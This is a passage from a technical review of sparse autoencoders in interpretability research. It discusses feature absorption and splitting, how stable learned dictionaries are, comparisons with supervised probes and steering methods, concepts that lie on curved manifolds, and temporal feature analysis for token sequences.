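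Peng and colleagues had raised the limit on active latents with dictionary size, from 32 to 128. When they raised it to 128 for the small dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. This suggests that splitting comes mainly from too low a limit. If an input has more features than the limit allows, covering two of them with one atom leaves room for another.

That conflicts with the report by Chanin and colleagues that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity does not prevent absorption, and with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot hold both a general feature and its special case. The conflict with Dorrell arises partly because he assumes an L1 penalty, which rewards any reduction in total activation. If an autoencoder instead has a fixed limit on active latents, using fewer than the limit brings no reward, so a generous limit removes the incentive to merge the two features. The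 conflict with Chanin and colleagues is harder to resolve. They studied individual failures inside language models, while Peng and colleagues measured how well the best latent matches a concept in embedding models, and a latent can match a concept well on average and still have exceptions.

The same study adds to the evidence on repeatability. About 70% of the atoms in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, while PCA components mostly did not match at all. But the two models' vectors have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, so a dictionary of 4,096 is hardly overcomplete. It contains mostly common features, which Song and colleagues also found to be stable. It remains doubtful whether rare features, the reason for building large dictionaries, are repeatable.

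### When the concept is already known

In image recognition, learning features without labels lost its appeal in the early 2010s, once labelled data was plentiful. Sparse autoencoders faced the same competition in 2025, when several groups compared them with simple supervised methods.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on a language model's activations and on the latents of a sparse autoencoder for more than a hundred classification tasks. The researchers chose conditions in which a good dictionary should help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. The probes trained on latents did better on some tasks. But using held-out data to choose between the two kinds of probe did not improve results overall compared with using only probes trained on activations.

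*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, also tested how well different methods control a model's output. Prompting worked best for making a model write about a given concept, and fine-tuning came second. The best way to detect a concept was to take the average activation when the concept was present, subtract the average when it was absent, and use the result as a direction. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results for detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar data, while probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder latents did worse. This was one reason the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

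These comparisons are fair for the tasks they cover, and the result isn't surprising. A probe learns from examples of the concept the researcher wants, whereas an autoencoder has to divide up everything in the activations without knowing which concepts will matter. Absorption adds to the autoencoder's disadvantage, because the latent that best fits a concept may miss some of its instances.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) gave the main reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They point out that the negative results concern concepts chosen in advance, while successful applications tend to use dictionaries to find something new. Researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of.

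Some later examples fit this description. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to debug deployed language models and to identify candidate biomarkers in a network trained on epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active). Among 16,000 atoms from DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one that responds to the shadows of dogs and one that responds to barbers but not to their customers. Probably nobody would have included these in a list of labels. But Fel and colleagues chose the examples by eye, so they do not show how often a dictionary finds something useful. Discovery also lacks the kind of controlled comparison that the supervised tasks have had, so it is unclear whether clustering, or reading the data with the help of a language model, would have found the same things. And once a researcher has found a new concept through a latent, a probe trained on labelled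 examples may still detect it better.

### Concepts that form curves

The generative model trained on dSprites used two latents for rotation, which is circular. Language models also represent some concepts along curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined activations of Llama 3.1 8B for texts that differed in one continuous or cyclical property, such as age, temperature, colour or day of the week. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds, with similar values close together. The curves also affect the model's predictions. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday gradually changed the next-token probabilities.

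A dictionary can represent such a curve in two ways. Suppose colours lie on a circle in a plane. The three atoms u₁, u₂ and u₃ from the earlier examples can reproduce every point of the circle with non-negative coefficients that change smoothly along it. Bhalla and colleagues use the term *capture* for this case, in which a small group of atoms covers the whole shape. The dictionary could instead have twelve atoms, each covering a narrow range of colours, and they call this *tiling*. Tiling allows a sparser code, since one active atom is often enough. Its latents are easy to name, such as "orange", but the list of latents does not show that orange lies between red and yellow.

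On artificial data in which each input combined several known shapes, autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared atoms, and with more, many redundant atoms were active at each point and few were specific to any shape. On real activations, Bhalla and colleagues found mostly the second problem, which they call *dilution*. Reconstruction can still be accurate when this happens, so the usual measures of quality do not reveal it.

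They suggest that this explains several of the other difficulties. Three atoms that cover a circle cover it equally well after any rotation, so different runs may produce different atoms. Raising a single latent moves an activation in a straight line off the curve, into a region the model doesn't normally use, which could be why steering with latents works poorly. And one atom from a diluted group may have no sensible description on its own. The explanation is plausible, and the reproducible subspaces Gerasimov and colleagues found are consistent with it. But the unstable latents in that study responded largely to substrings, punctuation and capital letters, and it is not obvious that these form smooth curves.

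As a remedy, Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of latents after training. They fit a statistical model to which latents are often active together and which rarely are, because latents that cover different parts of the same curve are rarely active at once. On the artificial data, this recovered the original shapes without labels. They acknowledge that latents with mixed responses make the method unreliable on real models, but consider it the best available option until someone develops a better kind of dictionary.

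### Text as a sequence

Olshausen and Field pointed out that sparse coding treats its coefficients as independent. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to successive tokens. An autoencoder's training loss is a sum over tokens, with no term connecting one token to the next, so the autoencoder treats a sentence's tokens as if they came in random order. It also assumes that the number of active features follows the same distribution throughout a text.

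Lubana and colleagues found that in language models, a weighted sum of the previous 500 activations could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current one. (Any 500 vectors would explain some of it, because they span up to 500 dimensions.) Activations also varied in steadily more dimensions later in the text, presumably because the model has more context to represent. An autoencoder that always uses the same number of latents can't adjust to this growth.

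Lubana and colleagues use the order of tokens much as Klindt and colleagues used the order of video frames. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two orthogonal parts. An attention mechanism predicts the first part from earlier tokens, and a sparse code describes the second, which is the new information. The first part tracked slowly changing information, such as the boundaries between events in a story. It also correctly parsed garden path sentences such as "The old man the boat", which initially mislead the reader. Ordinary autoencoders did worse on both.

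The independence assumption is only a preference, so a latent can stay active over many tokens. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script, for example, responds to most of the tokens in an Arabic passage. Lubana and colleagues also chose tasks in which the order of events matters, which should favor a method designed for sequences. Their sparse code describes only what is new at each token, so whether the predictable part can also be divided into features that people understand is a separate problem.
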